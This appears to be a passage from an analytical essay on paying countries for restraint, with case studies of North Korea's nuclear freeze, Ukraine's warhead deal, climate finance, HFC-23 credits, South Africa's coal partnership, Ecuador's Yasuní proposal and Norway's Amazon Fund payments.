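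Both assessments can be right, because the payment depended mainly on what inspectors could see. They could confirm that the reactor was cold and the building sites were idle, but they had no similar access to places where North Korea might be enriching uranium, and North Korea continued its nuclear work elsewhere. The value of the freeze, like the fair amount of oil, depends on whether North Korea would otherwise have finished and run its reactors. Critics who say it was too poor to finish them can argue that the oil was far too generous, but they must then accept that the plutonium threat was smaller too. Supporters who credit the deal with preventing hundreds of kilograms of plutonium a year have to assume that the reactors would have run, in which case the oil was a fair price for the lost electricity.

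After the discovery of the enrichment programme, the countries compensating North Korea could either continue despite its cheating, or stop and lose the plutonium freeze as well. They stopped the oil shipments, which upheld the principle that compensation depends on compliance. But North Korea had kept its small reactor and its fuel rods, so it could resume making plutonium within months, while the slower enrichment programme continued as before.

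### Ukraine's arsenal and its price

Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more nuclear weapons on its territory than Britain, France and China had between them. There were 1,900 strategic warheads, which long-range missiles and bombers could carry to the United States, and about 2,500 smaller tactical weapons. The tactical weapons had all gone to Russia by May 1992, and Ukraine had received nothing for them. The government had said it intended to give up the rest too, but it wanted something in return.

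*The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), a history by a former US ambassador to Ukraine who worked on the negotiations, lists four Ukrainian demands: security once the weapons were gone, payment for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of destroying missiles and silos, and a say in how all this happened. Talks with Russia alone seemed to succeed in September 1993 but collapsed almost immediately. In November the Ukrainian parliament raised the pressure by approving a nuclear arms reduction treaty with conditions, one of which implied that Ukraine need eliminate only 42% of its warheads.

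The United States then brokered a three-way deal, which Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Russia would take the warheads apart and return their value to Ukraine as fuel for its nuclear power stations, minus the cost of converting the uranium. The annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) set the first exchange at 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for at least 200 warheads, with both deliveries due within ten months. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million from a separate contract to buy Russian uranium. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling its missiles, silos and bombers.

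Two further terms appeared in private letters instead of the published text. Kravchuk promised to hand over every warhead by 1 June 1996, and Yeltsin promised to pay for the uranium in the tactical weapons that Russia had already taken. Kravchuk feared criticism at home for moving so fast, and Yeltsin's government feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for payment too. Russian and Ukrainian officials soon agreed on $400–520 million, which Russia would deduct from Ukraine's gas debts. An American negotiator had pointed out that Russia was unlikely to collect those debts, so the payment probably cost Russia much less than its face value.

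### What was paid and what was only promised

Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in Budapest on 5 December 1994. The United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum there the same day, which set out their security assurances to Ukraine.

| Term | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reactor fuel for the strategic warheads | Russia shipped it from 1994, as the warheads left |
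| Debt relief for the tactical warheads | Russia agreed to it in 1994; the two sides settled a last dispute in May 1996 |
| American dismantlement aid | The United States had committed almost $400 million by April 1996 |
| Respect for Ukraine's borders, and no use of force | Russia broke this promise in 2014 and again in 2022 |
| No economic coercion | Russia applied trade sanctions in 2013 to keep Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union |

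The first three terms were payments that Ukraine could count as they arrived. A White House fact sheet of June 1996, reproduced with the US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994), reported that all the warheads had left Ukraine and that fuel was arriving on schedule. But none of these payments compensated Ukraine for losing a nuclear deterrent, and only the assurances dealt with security. The fuel and debt relief paid for uranium, much as in an ordinary sale, and the dismantlement aid covered a conversion cost.

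American officials had designed the assurances to add as little as possible to existing commitments. Pifer recounts that James Baker, the secretary of state, agreed to them in 1992 on condition that they only repeated those commitments. The promise not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons came with membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the promise to respect its borders came from the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The three governments promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council only if an attack or threat involved nuclear weapons, and Russia could veto that help. If anyone questioned whether a signatory was keeping its word, the parties would "consult".

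The officials also avoided the word "guarantee", which the United States reserved for commitments like those to its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance", so the Americans read a statement into the negotiating record that the word meant "assurance" throughout. The other two delegations accepted this. Yet a record of the presidents' meeting from the Clinton Library (1994) includes a promise of "full guarantees of security". The negotiators understood the weaker meaning, but it was much less clear to the public. The Kyiv Post's *Text of 1994 Budapest Memorandum* says in its introduction that the three countries were to guarantee Ukraine's sovereignty under the document.

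Some Ukrainians thought at the time that Ukraine had received too little. The leader of an opposition group in parliament said Kravchuk had "shamefully surrendered to American and Russian pressure", according to the Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*.

### Whether Ukraine could have used the weapons

The value of what Ukraine gave up depends on whether the arsenal could have protected the country. According to both governments, launching a missile from Ukraine required orders from Russia's rocket forces headquarters as well as from the Ukrainian president. Russian officials kept warning that Ukraine was trying to gain sole control. American officials thought Ukraine might have the technical ability to do so, but believed the Russians were exaggerating the danger.

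Ukraine had physical possession of the weapons. In the autumn of 1993, American officials were surprised to learn that only Ukrainian troops guarded the stored warheads and staffed the launch centres. Ukraine could therefore refuse to hand the weapons over, which gave it bargaining power. But Russia had removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage, so Ukraine probably could not have fired them at short notice.

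Turning the warheads and missiles into a lasting deterrent would have been harder. Shortly after independence, Ukrainian officials spent a day with officers of the missile force working out what it would take. Many of the weapons would reach the end of their service lives by the late 1990s. Ukraine had no test site and no source of tritium, a gas that boosts a warhead's power and decays over time. A new nuclear infrastructure would have cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions. The government never published this review, perhaps because it would have weakened its negotiating position. Ukraine had a reason to let others overestimate F in the acceptance condition.

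In Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* (2014), Pifer concluded that keeping its nuclear weapons was not "a real option" for Ukraine. At best, he wrote, Ukraine could have kept a few for a time at enormous cost, while facing Russian pressure without international support. Pifer helped negotiate the deal, so he has some stake in this conclusion, but the technical problems he describes are hard to dismiss.

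A determined Ukrainian government might have managed to keep a small arsenal. Ukraine had built the more modern missiles itself and had the expertise to maintain them, although Russia had built and serviced the older ones. In July 1993 Ukraine's parliament voted 226 to 15 for a doctrine claiming ownership of the weapons. Some officials in the first Bush administration had thought that a Ukrainian nuclear force would be a useful hedge against a resurgent Russia. But keeping the weapons would have meant giving up Western aid and risking a crisis with Russia while Ukraine's economy was collapsing. The penalty for refusing was probably a stronger reason to sign than anything in the Budapest Memorandum.

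### Irreversible restraint for a revocable promise

Russia broke its promise in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders when it annexed Crimea and backed a war in eastern Ukraine in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The memorandum obliged nobody to defend Ukraine. The United States and Britain had promised little beyond not attacking it themselves, so they could keep their promises without intervening.

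Ukraine's deal handled the exchange of goods well. Warheads went to Russia while fuel came back, so either side could stop if the other did. When a dispute over debt relief threatened to delay the last warheads in May 1996, the two governments quickly resolved it. Ukraine lost that leverage when the last trains left at the end of the month, but the assurances, which mattered most for its security, had to hold for decades afterward. Even a promise with a 98% chance of being kept in any given year has only about a two-in-three chance of being kept for twenty years.

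Unlike Ukraine, North Korea could answer a broken promise by restarting its reactor, and it did so when the oil stopped. This ability protected North Korea but made the freeze less valuable to the countries paying for it, because the freeze could end within weeks. Countries that pay for restraint want it to be permanent, but the more permanent it is, the more the country accepting it needs payment in advance or a promise that the payers would suffer for breaking.

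Russia's attacks on Ukraine show that a written promise offers little protection when the country that made it is also the main threat and faces no automatic penalty for breaking it. They do not prove that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons. Nobody knows whether the weapons would still have worked by 2014, or whether Russia would have moved against Ukraine much earlier to seize them. The assurances also looked more reliable in 1994, when few people expected a major war between the two countries.

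Ukraine had tried to get something stronger in July 1993, when its deputy foreign minister, Borys Tarasyuk, proposed a treaty on security guarantees. American officials firmly resisted. Neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty that needed the Senate's approval. A binding commitment to defend Ukraine would have come much closer to compensating it for its lost deterrent. It would also have been a far greater burden on the United States than providing reactor fuel and dismantlement aid, perhaps greater than any American government would have accepted in exchange for the warheads.

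## Climate finance as payment for cutting emissions

North Korea and Ukraine bargained over reactors and warheads that inspectors could count, whereas greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and forests in every country. The money meant to help developing countries limit these emissions is also far larger than anything in the nuclear deals. Developed countries reported $136.7 billion of climate finance for 2024 alone, but very little of it depended on a country giving anything up.

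### The bargain in the 1992 convention

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, two years after the London meeting created the ozone fund. Donors had insisted in London that the fund set no precedent, but the convention borrowed the fund's central phrase. Article 4.3 (United Nations 1992) requires richer countries to pay the "agreed full incremental costs" of the measures that developing countries take under the convention, and the full cost of certain reports that those countries file.

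Under Article 4.7 of the UN climate convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries deliver finance and technology. Article 5 of the ozone treaty has similar wording, but Article 4.7 adds that development and ending poverty are developing countries' "first and overriding priorities".

The two treaties differ much more in what they require of the recipients. Under the ozone treaty, developing countries accepted deadlines for freezing and then ending their use of CFCs. Under the climate convention, they agreed to count their emissions, draw up programmes to limit them and cooperate on technology, with no ceiling or deadline. A country could do less if it received no support, but even a great deal of support did not oblige it to cut its emissions by any particular amount.

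Incremental cost was also harder to define. The extra cost of a solar farm depends on whether the country would otherwise have built a coal plant, and that requires a guess about national energy policy for each of thousands of projects. The convention's secretariat was still working on a method in July 1993, according to the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee for a Framework Convention on Climate Change's *Approaches to the determination of agreed full incremental costs* (1993).

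### Oil exporters' claim for lost income

Under Article 4.8, members are to give "full consideration" to developing countries harmed by climate change or by "response measures", meaning other countries' efforts to cut emissions. The article's list of these countries includes those that depend heavily on fossil fuel income. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters have used the article to seek compensation for oil they expect not to sell.

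China asked for money to give up chemicals that its own people would have used, whereas an oil exporter asks for money because its customers are giving up oil. The exporter could collect the money without cutting its own production. For a country that exports 2 billion barrels a year, a $5 drop in the price per barrel would cost $10 billion a year, more than twice what the ozone fund has approved since 1991. Nobody could say how much of the drop was due to climate policy.

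The article gives exporters a subject to negotiate over but no right to payment. Members have a forum on the subject but could not agree on it at their 2026 conference, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung wrote it for Third World Network, a group sympathetic to developing countries.

### Pledges that depend on finance

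Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own emissions pledge. Many developing countries give two targets, one they will meet alone and a stricter one they will meet with help. In its 2022 pledge, for example, Indonesia offered to keep its 2030 emissions 31.89% below a projected level on its own, or 43.20% below it with international support. The projected level is 2,869 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so the extra cut that depends on support is about 324 million tonnes.

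Indonesia's conditional target resembles an offer to sell emissions cuts, but it has no fixed price and no buyer has to accept it. Indonesia also made the emissions projection itself, and a higher projection makes both targets easier to meet. A government that hopes for money has a reason to move measures it would take anyway into the conditional target. Hoel and Schneider's model predicts similar behaviour from countries that expect someone to pay for their restraint.

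India's 2022 pledge was looser still. India said that, with the help of technology transfer and low-cost international finance, half of its electricity generating capacity would be non-fossil by 2030. In July 2025 it announced that it had reached this share five years early. It still considered the finance inadequate, but solar power was cheap enough to make up for much of the shortfall. Coal continued to produce most of India's electricity, because solar panels run for fewer hours than coal plants.

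In negotiations, developing countries still argue that they cannot accept more ambitious limits while richer countries fail to deliver the money they promised, according to Reuters' *Wealthy countries' climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says*.

### The $100 billion promise

At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. The Copenhagen Accord ("The World and Japan" Database, 2009) makes this promise "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". Transparency mattered a great deal to the United States, which, according to *Implications of the Copenhagen Accord for Global Climate Governance*, refused to move on most other issues until large developing countries let outsiders check their emission cuts.

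The promise therefore began as part of a political exchange, but the accord did not define a meaningful cut or specify what would happen to the money if a country fell short. Developed countries also made the promise jointly, so no single government owed a particular share.

Developed countries missed their $100 billion climate finance goal in 2020 and 2021. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, publishes the official totals. *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports $115.9 billion for 2022, $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024. These totals combine grants, loans, share purchases, export credits and private investment that public money helped to attract.

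Loans made up 67% of public climate finance in 2024 and grants 29%, according to Argus Media. The official total includes each loan at face value, although the borrower must repay it. Suppose a country can borrow $100 million on the market at 6% and a donor lends it the same amount at 2%, with the principal due after 20 years. The repayments are worth about $54 million today, so the donor has in effect given about $46 million. If the donor charged 6%, it would in effect have given nothing, but the loan would still add $100 million to the official total, the same as the loan at 2%.

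Only the $46 million would count towards T in the acceptance condition. A market-rate loan can still help a country that no bank would lend to, but it does little to compensate a country that could have borrowed elsewhere.

Two groups have recalculated the climate finance total. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) matched promises with recorded payments. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating "true value" of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026) estimated the grant equivalent of the loans. It also discounted projects with little connection to the climate.

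| Measure of climate finance for 2024 | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Official total | 136.7 |
| Public finance only | 101.6 |
| Public finance traced to payments (Rivera and colleagues) | 60.4 |
| "True value" (Oxfam) | 33–45 |

Rivera and colleagues estimate that $13–16 billion of the gap between promises and payments is money still to come, since donors usually pay years after they commit. Oxfam, which campaigns for more aid, used judgement in deciding how much to discount projects with weak climate content. But even by the official figures, most of the finance is loans, and the two recalculations correct for different problems, so the finance may be worth less to recipients than either correction alone suggests.

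Most of the money was tied to specific projects. A donor that lends a government money for a wind farm can check that it is built, but the government may open a coal mine the next year without losing the loan. One high-speed railway in India accounted for more climate finance than all off-grid solar and mini-grids in developing countries. About a quarter of the total went to adaptation, or coping with floods, droughts and other effects of climate change. Adaptation money may be owed as compensation for harm, but it does not pay anyone to emit less.

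### The $300 billion goal

In November 2024, at a conference in Baku, governments replaced the old target with at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called on everyone, including private investors, to raise at least $1.3 trillion a year. Developing countries had put their needs at $600 billion or more, and India was among those that called the decision "too little, too late", according to Hindustan Times' *Far from meeting developing nations' needs*. The decision again mentioned meaningful mitigation without specifying which emissions cuts countries would have to make to receive the money.

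Countries can meet some of the increase over the $100 billion goal by counting more of the lending that development banks already do. The $100 billion goal covered only the part of this lending that the OECD attributed to developed countries, while the new goal lets countries count all of it. On the 2024 figures in the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024*, this change would add $20.8 billion without any increase in lending.

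Public money pledged for developing countries' climate work fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*. By then, the United States had stopped contributing to international climate funds. Development aid, which supplies most public climate finance, had fallen by 23.1% in 2025, according to a Heinrich Böll Foundation report cited in news.at's *UNO-Klimakonferenz mit Klimafinanzierung als "Dauerbrenner"*.

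### The 2026 conference in Antalya

The convention's members met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 for their thirty-first conference, COP31, which ended two days late on 22 November. The Turkish and Australian presidencies had proposed a political statement called the Antalya pact, but the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). They objected that it did not clearly mention cutting fossil fuels. The pact has no standing, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) explains.

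COP31 members adopted 46 decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. One set up the 2027–28 stage of a work programme on developed countries' duty to provide finance.

Three accounts differ on who caused the collapse, and all come from people with a stake in the dispute. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for threatening to walk out unless the text referred to a "transition away from fossil fuels". They estimate that more than 100 developing countries did not support including a roadmap for that transition, and report that many were ready to accept the pact despite its weak finance provisions. Presidency sources told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted wording from earlier decisions and that the EU then objected over trade (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). The EU's explanation was that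 the text weakened earlier commitments.

The EU wanted stronger language on fossil fuels and developing countries wanted money, so in principle they could have made a trade. But the EU was not offering to pay more. Before the conference its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, had called discussions of new money "dead in the water", according to *COP31's failure*, an opinion article in Mint.

Governments also failed to settle an earlier promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035, because they could not agree on a baseline, the amount to be tripled. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* gives a 2024 figure of $34.7 billion, which would triple to about $104 billion. A proposed target of $120 billion, which members also left undecided, implies a baseline of $40 billion.

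### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism paid strictly for results. A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that it kept out of the air. Companies and governments in richer countries bought the credits to meet their emissions limits.

HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, was an especially profitable source of credits. Plants can destroy the gas by burning it at high temperature. The scheme's rules treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a plant produces 30 kilograms of HFC-23 for each tonne of refrigerant, destroying it earns 351 credits. At €10 a credit, the plant receives €3,510, and if destruction costs €0.20 per credit, it spends about €70.

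These prices are illustrative, but the gap between them is consistent with Wara's estimates. The ozone fund would have based its payment on the €70, because it pays incremental cost. The carbon market paid the same price for every credit, however little the cut cost, and the difference between price and cost went to the plant's owners and to governments that taxed them.

The scheme's managers foresaw that owners might make more refrigerant just to destroy the waste. They limited credits to plants with several years of past production, and capped both the output and the share of waste gas that could earn credits. The caps did not remove the incentive, because a plant operating below them could still earn more by producing more. Lambert Schneider found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) that some plants generated less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits than when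 they could.

The evidence from Russia is stronger. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) studied a related Kyoto scheme in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*. They found that every project that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, raised its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for destroying the extra. Rising refrigerant sales alone could explain higher output, but not why waste gas rose just when it became profitable.

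Plants were paid for destroying HFC-23, but the payments were not conditional on limiting how much of the gas they produced. The European Union, the main buyer of the credits, stopped accepting them in 2013. A government can simply require a cut that costs as little as destroying this gas. In 2016 India ordered its manufacturers to destroy it at their own expense, and the Kigali Amendment later made destruction mandatory for its members.

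### South Africa's coal partnership

South Africa gets more than 80% of its electricity from coal. In November 2021 France, Germany, Britain, the United States and the European Union offered it $8.5 billion over three to five years to move away from coal sooner, under a Just Energy Transition Partnership. They expected this to prevent 1–1.5 billion tonnes of emissions over 20 years. Indonesia, Vietnam and Senegal later made similar agreements.

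Only about 4% of the offer to South Africa, some $330 million, was grants. Most of the rest was loans, with some guarantees. The whole offer works out at roughly $6–9 per tonne of avoided emissions, but the grants alone come to 22–33 cents per tonne. In its 2022 investment plan, South Africa estimated that it needed about $98 billion over the first five years, so the offer covered less than a tenth of the need. The $98 billion included investment in new industries such as electric vehicles and hydrogen, so not all of it was a cost of giving up coal.

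South Africa closed its Komati coal station in October 2022, but Komati was at the end of its working life and would probably have closed anyway. Three other old stations, Camden, Grootvlei and Hendrina, were the larger test. After record power cuts, the state electricity company, Eskom, decided to keep them open until 2030, several years longer than planned. Closing them on time would have removed electricity that the country badly needed, and cheap loans could not replace it immediately.

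Much of the early money did not depend on closures. France and Germany each signed a €300 million loan to the South African treasury in November 2022. A planned $500 million package from the Climate Investment Funds, a group of funds that work through development banks, was tied more closely to the three stations. South Africa had to renegotiate that package after the delay.

In March 2025 the United States left the group of donors funding South Africa's move away from coal and withdrew its pledge of about $1.06 billion, nearly all of it potential commercial investment. Other donors had joined or raised their offers by then, so South Africa still had pledges of $12.8 billion. But the withdrawal showed that a new government could cancel a promise meant to support decades of investment. South Africa had kept its coal stations, which limited what it could lose if donors left but also gave donors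 little assurance that their money would bring closures forward.

### Why the ozone model did not carry over

The climate convention copied the ozone treaty's promise to pay, but it lacked most of what had made that promise affordable and effective.

| | Ozone treaty | Climate agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | $4.38 billion approved by the fund, 1991–2025 | $136.7 billion reported for 2024 |
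| Activities affected | Making and using a few groups of chemicals | Energy, transport, industry, farming, forestry and waste |
| Substitutes at the start | Expensive, but expected soon | Missing or costly in many sectors |
| Trade penalty for non-members | Ban on trade in the controlled chemicals | None |

Official climate finance for one year was thus about 31 times what the ozone fund approved in 35 years, yet it was a small part of all climate spending. Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026) reports a UN estimate of $1.9 trillion a year for 2023 and 2024, across rich and poor countries. If donors paid only $10 a tonne for cuts of 10 billion tonnes a year, they would need $100 billion a year in grants. Agreeing a price for each factory, as the ozone fund's committee did, would also be impossible across whole economies.

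The lack of a penalty is partly deliberate. Under Article 3.5 of the convention, members should not use climate measures as arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice without losing access to other members' markets as a result.

The EU now puts a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods, which gives foreign exporters a reason to cut emissions. Countries could avoid the ozone treaty's trade ban by joining the treaty, but they cannot avoid this charge by joining a climate agreement, because it depends on how a factory made the goods and what carbon price it paid at home. Developing countries see the charge as an extra cost, and many criticised such measures in Antalya. The ozone treaty had offered them money along with its trade restrictions.

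### Falling costs of clean energy

Substitutes for fossil fuels in electricity are no longer expensive, which seriously weakens the case for pessimism. The International Renewable Energy Agency (2025) found in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* that the cost of solar electricity had fallen by about 90% since 2010 and that of battery storage by 93%. Of the renewable capacity added in 2024, 91% produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Investment has also shifted towards low-carbon energy, which received 7% of the world's fixed investment in 2024, compared with 4% for fossil fuels (OECD, 2026).

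This reduces F in the acceptance condition, because a country that forgoes a new coal plant loses little if a solar plant with batteries can supply most of the same power at lower cost. In Antalya, about 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035. Carbon Brief lists the target among the results reached outside the formal negotiations, where nobody needed to settle who would compensate whom.

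Lower costs do not remove the need for finance, because almost all of a solar farm's cost comes at the start. Suppose a farm costs $1,000 per kilowatt, lasts 25 years and produces 1,750 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt. If its owner borrows at 4%, the capital cost is about 3.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 12%, a rate more typical of a poor country, it is about 7.3 cents. A low-interest loan can therefore determine whether clean power is the better choice, so the case for lending is stronger than it appears from the official totals.

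Closing a coal station early is harder than not building one. Because the station already exists, a new solar farm has to compete with its running costs alone, and workers and nearby towns depend on it. Steel, cement, aviation and farming also have fewer cheap alternatives than electricity does. Payments could be useful in these areas, but they would have to be tied to an actual closure or conversion.

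Cheap clean energy hurts countries that sell fossil fuels by shrinking their market. But it would do so even without a climate agreement, which weakens their claim that other countries' climate policies caused the loss. An exporter has a better case for payment if it agrees to leave its own oil in the ground.

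## Payments for oil left in the ground and forests left standing

In 2007, President Rafael Correa told the UN General Assembly that Ecuador would leave 846 million barrels of oil, about a fifth of its reserves, under Yasuní National Park if other countries paid it at least $3.6 billion. The park is in the Amazon, has some of the richest wildlife on Earth and is home to two Indigenous peoples who avoid outside contact. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013), the government valued the oil at $7.2 billion, asked other countries for half and counted the rest as Ecuador's own contribution.

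The ozone fund mostly paid for new equipment, whereas Ecuador wanted money for lost income. In the acceptance condition, the forgone income F was $7.2 billion and the payment T was $3.6 billion, so the deal was worth accepting only if Ecuador's own people valued an undrilled park at $3.6 billion or more. The payment came to about $4.26 a barrel. Ecuador estimated that burning the oil would release 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the price was about $8.85 a tonne. UN carbon credits averaged $16 a tonne in 2009, so the offer looked cheap, provided that nobody else pumped more oil to replace Ecuador's.

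F also changed with the oil price, while the request stayed at $3.6 billion. UNDP later valued the oil at more than $10 billion, so the request would have covered only about a third of its value.

### A trust fund with refundable certificates

Ecuador and UNDP set up a trust fund in August 2010 to use contributions to finance hydroelectric, geothermal, wind and solar projects. The projects would pay a yearly return into a second account for forest protection, reforestation, social programmes and research. The government held three of the six full seats on the steering committee, plus the casting vote, so it would have largely controlled how the money was spent.

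Anyone who gave at least $50,000 would receive a Yasuní Guarantee Certificate for that amount. The certificate paid no interest and never expired. Under UNDP's *Standard Administrative Arrangement (SAA) for the Ecuador Yasuni ITT Trust Fund*, holders could claim their money back from the government if it decided to look for oil in the ITT field.

This protection would have weakened over time, because Ecuador would owe only the original sum. At an interest rate of 6%, $100 repaid after 20 years has a present value of about $31, so a government that drilled then would have returned less than a third of the value Ecuador had received.

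Donors gave very little:

| | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Ecuador's request | 3,600 |
| Minimum it wanted by the end of 2011 | 100 |
| Committed to the fund by August 2013 | 52.2 |
| Deposited by August 2013 | 10.2 |
| Refunded by the end of 2014 | 8.6 |

Italy accounted for $44 million of the commitments, after agreeing to what Climate Home News describes as a €35 million debt swap, but only $3.9 million of that arrived. *Sell the oil deposits!* (Bucaram, Fernandez and Grijalva, 2016) gives broader totals of $336 million pledged and $13.3 million delivered. The amount delivered includes a separate national trust, according to *The Government will reimburse Yasuni taxpayers exceeding $ 50,000* (Ecuador Times, 2013). The government's fundraising team had spent $7.3 million.

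Correa withdrew the offer on 15 August 2013. "The world has failed us," he said, as quoted in ZComm's *Resource Extraction and the Yasuni National Park*. The accounts in UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window* show that the fund never financed a project. It returned most of the contributions, so the promise of refunds was largely kept, though the sum was very small.

### Why donors refused

Germany was the donor Ecuador most needed. Its parliament had backed the proposal in 2008, and Correa said Germany had pledged $50 million a year. But in September 2010 a new development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute, and his spokesman denied that Germany had ever committed itself, according to Energia.gr's *Germany won't contribute to Ecuador nature-for-oil plan*. Niebel preferred REDD+, a UN-backed approach that pays developing countries to reduce deforestation. He was often quoted as saying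 that Germany did not pay "for doing nothing", Imme Scholz recalls in her exchange with Pamela Martin, *Ecuador’s Yasuní-ITT Initiative*.

Niebel also feared setting a precedent. At $4.26 a barrel, a country with 100 billion barrels could ask for $426 billion. According to a first-hand account of the 2010 climate talks in Cancún, republished by Films For Action (2024), delegates from rich countries said privately that the precedent worried them more than the sum. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, also supported the proposal, which probably did not reassure them.

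Supporters of the proposal replied that Yasuní was a special case because of its wildlife and its isolated peoples. The economist Carlos Larrea still defends the proposal as a possible model for biodiverse developing countries (Larrea, in *The Legacy of Ecuador’s Yasuní-ITT Initiative*). Limiting the model to such countries would exclude the Gulf states but not Brazil, Indonesia and Venezuela, which have both oil and rainforest.

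Donors also doubted that the oil would stay in the ground. Correa openly kept a "Plan B" to drill. In October 2009 he signed an agreement letting Russian companies explore a neighbouring block, and in March 2010 he announced that Ecuador would start applying for drilling licences in the Yasuní field itself. Martin argues that this weakened donors' trust. But if Ecuador had ruled out drilling, donors would have had nothing to pay for. The economist Bård Harstad compared the arrangement to holding a hostage for ransom. Ecuador relied on the certificates to reassure donors, but annual payments for as long as the oil stayed untouched would have given later governments a stronger reason to keep the promise.

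### Whether other producers would replace the oil

Bucaram and colleagues objected that buyers could easily replace Ecuador's oil with oil from elsewhere, including other Ecuadorian fields. When a producer withholds oil, the price rises, so other producers pump more and consumers use less. The share of the cut that remains is roughly

d ÷ (d + s)

where d is the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1%, and s is the percentage by which other producers raise output. If both are 0.3, half the cut remains. If s is 0.6, only a third does. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2024) use estimates of these two responses to work out how much displacement limits on oil supply would cause.

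The ZNetwork opinion piece *Ecuador just showed the world what it means to take climate change* uses the same logic to defend leaving the oil alone. It claims that keeping 726 million barrels in the ground would prevent 156 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. By Ecuador's own ratio, burning that much oil would release about 349 million tonnes, so even this defence implies that more than half the benefit would be lost. On that basis, Ecuador's 2007 offer would cost about $20 a tonne rather than $8.85. Displacement weakens the case for protecting the park much less, because most oil fields elsewhere don't lie under places like Yasuní.

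Bucaram and colleagues added that the park had been legally protected for decades, so a payment would buy no additional conservation. Ecuador later decided to drill there, which makes their argument hard to accept.

Germany instead offered €34.5 million for conservation in the wider Yasuní reserve. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erhalt des Yasuní Nationalparks in Ecuador* (2014), a German government reply to members of parliament, this money would reward measurable forest protection. It placed no limit on oil extraction. Ecuador cancelled the programme in August 2013, agreed to resume it in February 2014 and licensed drilling in the Yasuní field that May. In December it ended all environmental cooperation with Germany, according to Ecuador Times' *Ecuador finished the environmental cooperation with Germany and returns $ 8.5 million* (2014).

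### The 2023 referendum

In 2014, campaigners submitted about 758,000 signatures for a referendum. They needed 584,000, but the electoral authority accepted only about 360,000. Ecuador began producing oil from the field in 2016. The vote took place on 20 August 2023, and nearly 59% chose to stop drilling and leave more than 700 million barrels in the ground, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

The government had a year to withdraw, but it closed the first well only in August 2024 and planned to spend several more years closing the rest. In a judgment published in March 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to carry out the voters' decision.

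Ecuadorians had voted to leave the oil in the ground without the payment their government had sought for doing so. Most voters apparently valued the park more than the remaining oil, though the slow closure of the oil field suggests that the treasury found the income harder to give up. The vote also gives future donors a reason to wait and see whether a country will restrain itself without payment.

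### Norway's payments to Brazil

Norway chose to pay for forests, and only after satellite data showed that clearing had fallen. In 2008 it promised up to $1 billion to the new Amazon Fund, which Brazil's development bank manages. The baseline was average yearly clearing between 1996 and 2005, about 19,500 square kilometres, and Brazil was to update it every five years. Each hectare by which clearing fell below the baseline counted as 100 tonnes of carbon, or 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide, each of those hectares was worth $1,835.

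By 2018, Norway had paid Brazil about $1.2 billion for reducing deforestation, but the payment formula could have justified $2.2 billion for 2012 alone. Brazil cleared about 4,600 square kilometres of forest that year, compared with an updated baseline of 16,500. Donors were never going to pay the full amount, so protecting another hectare brought Brazil no extra money.

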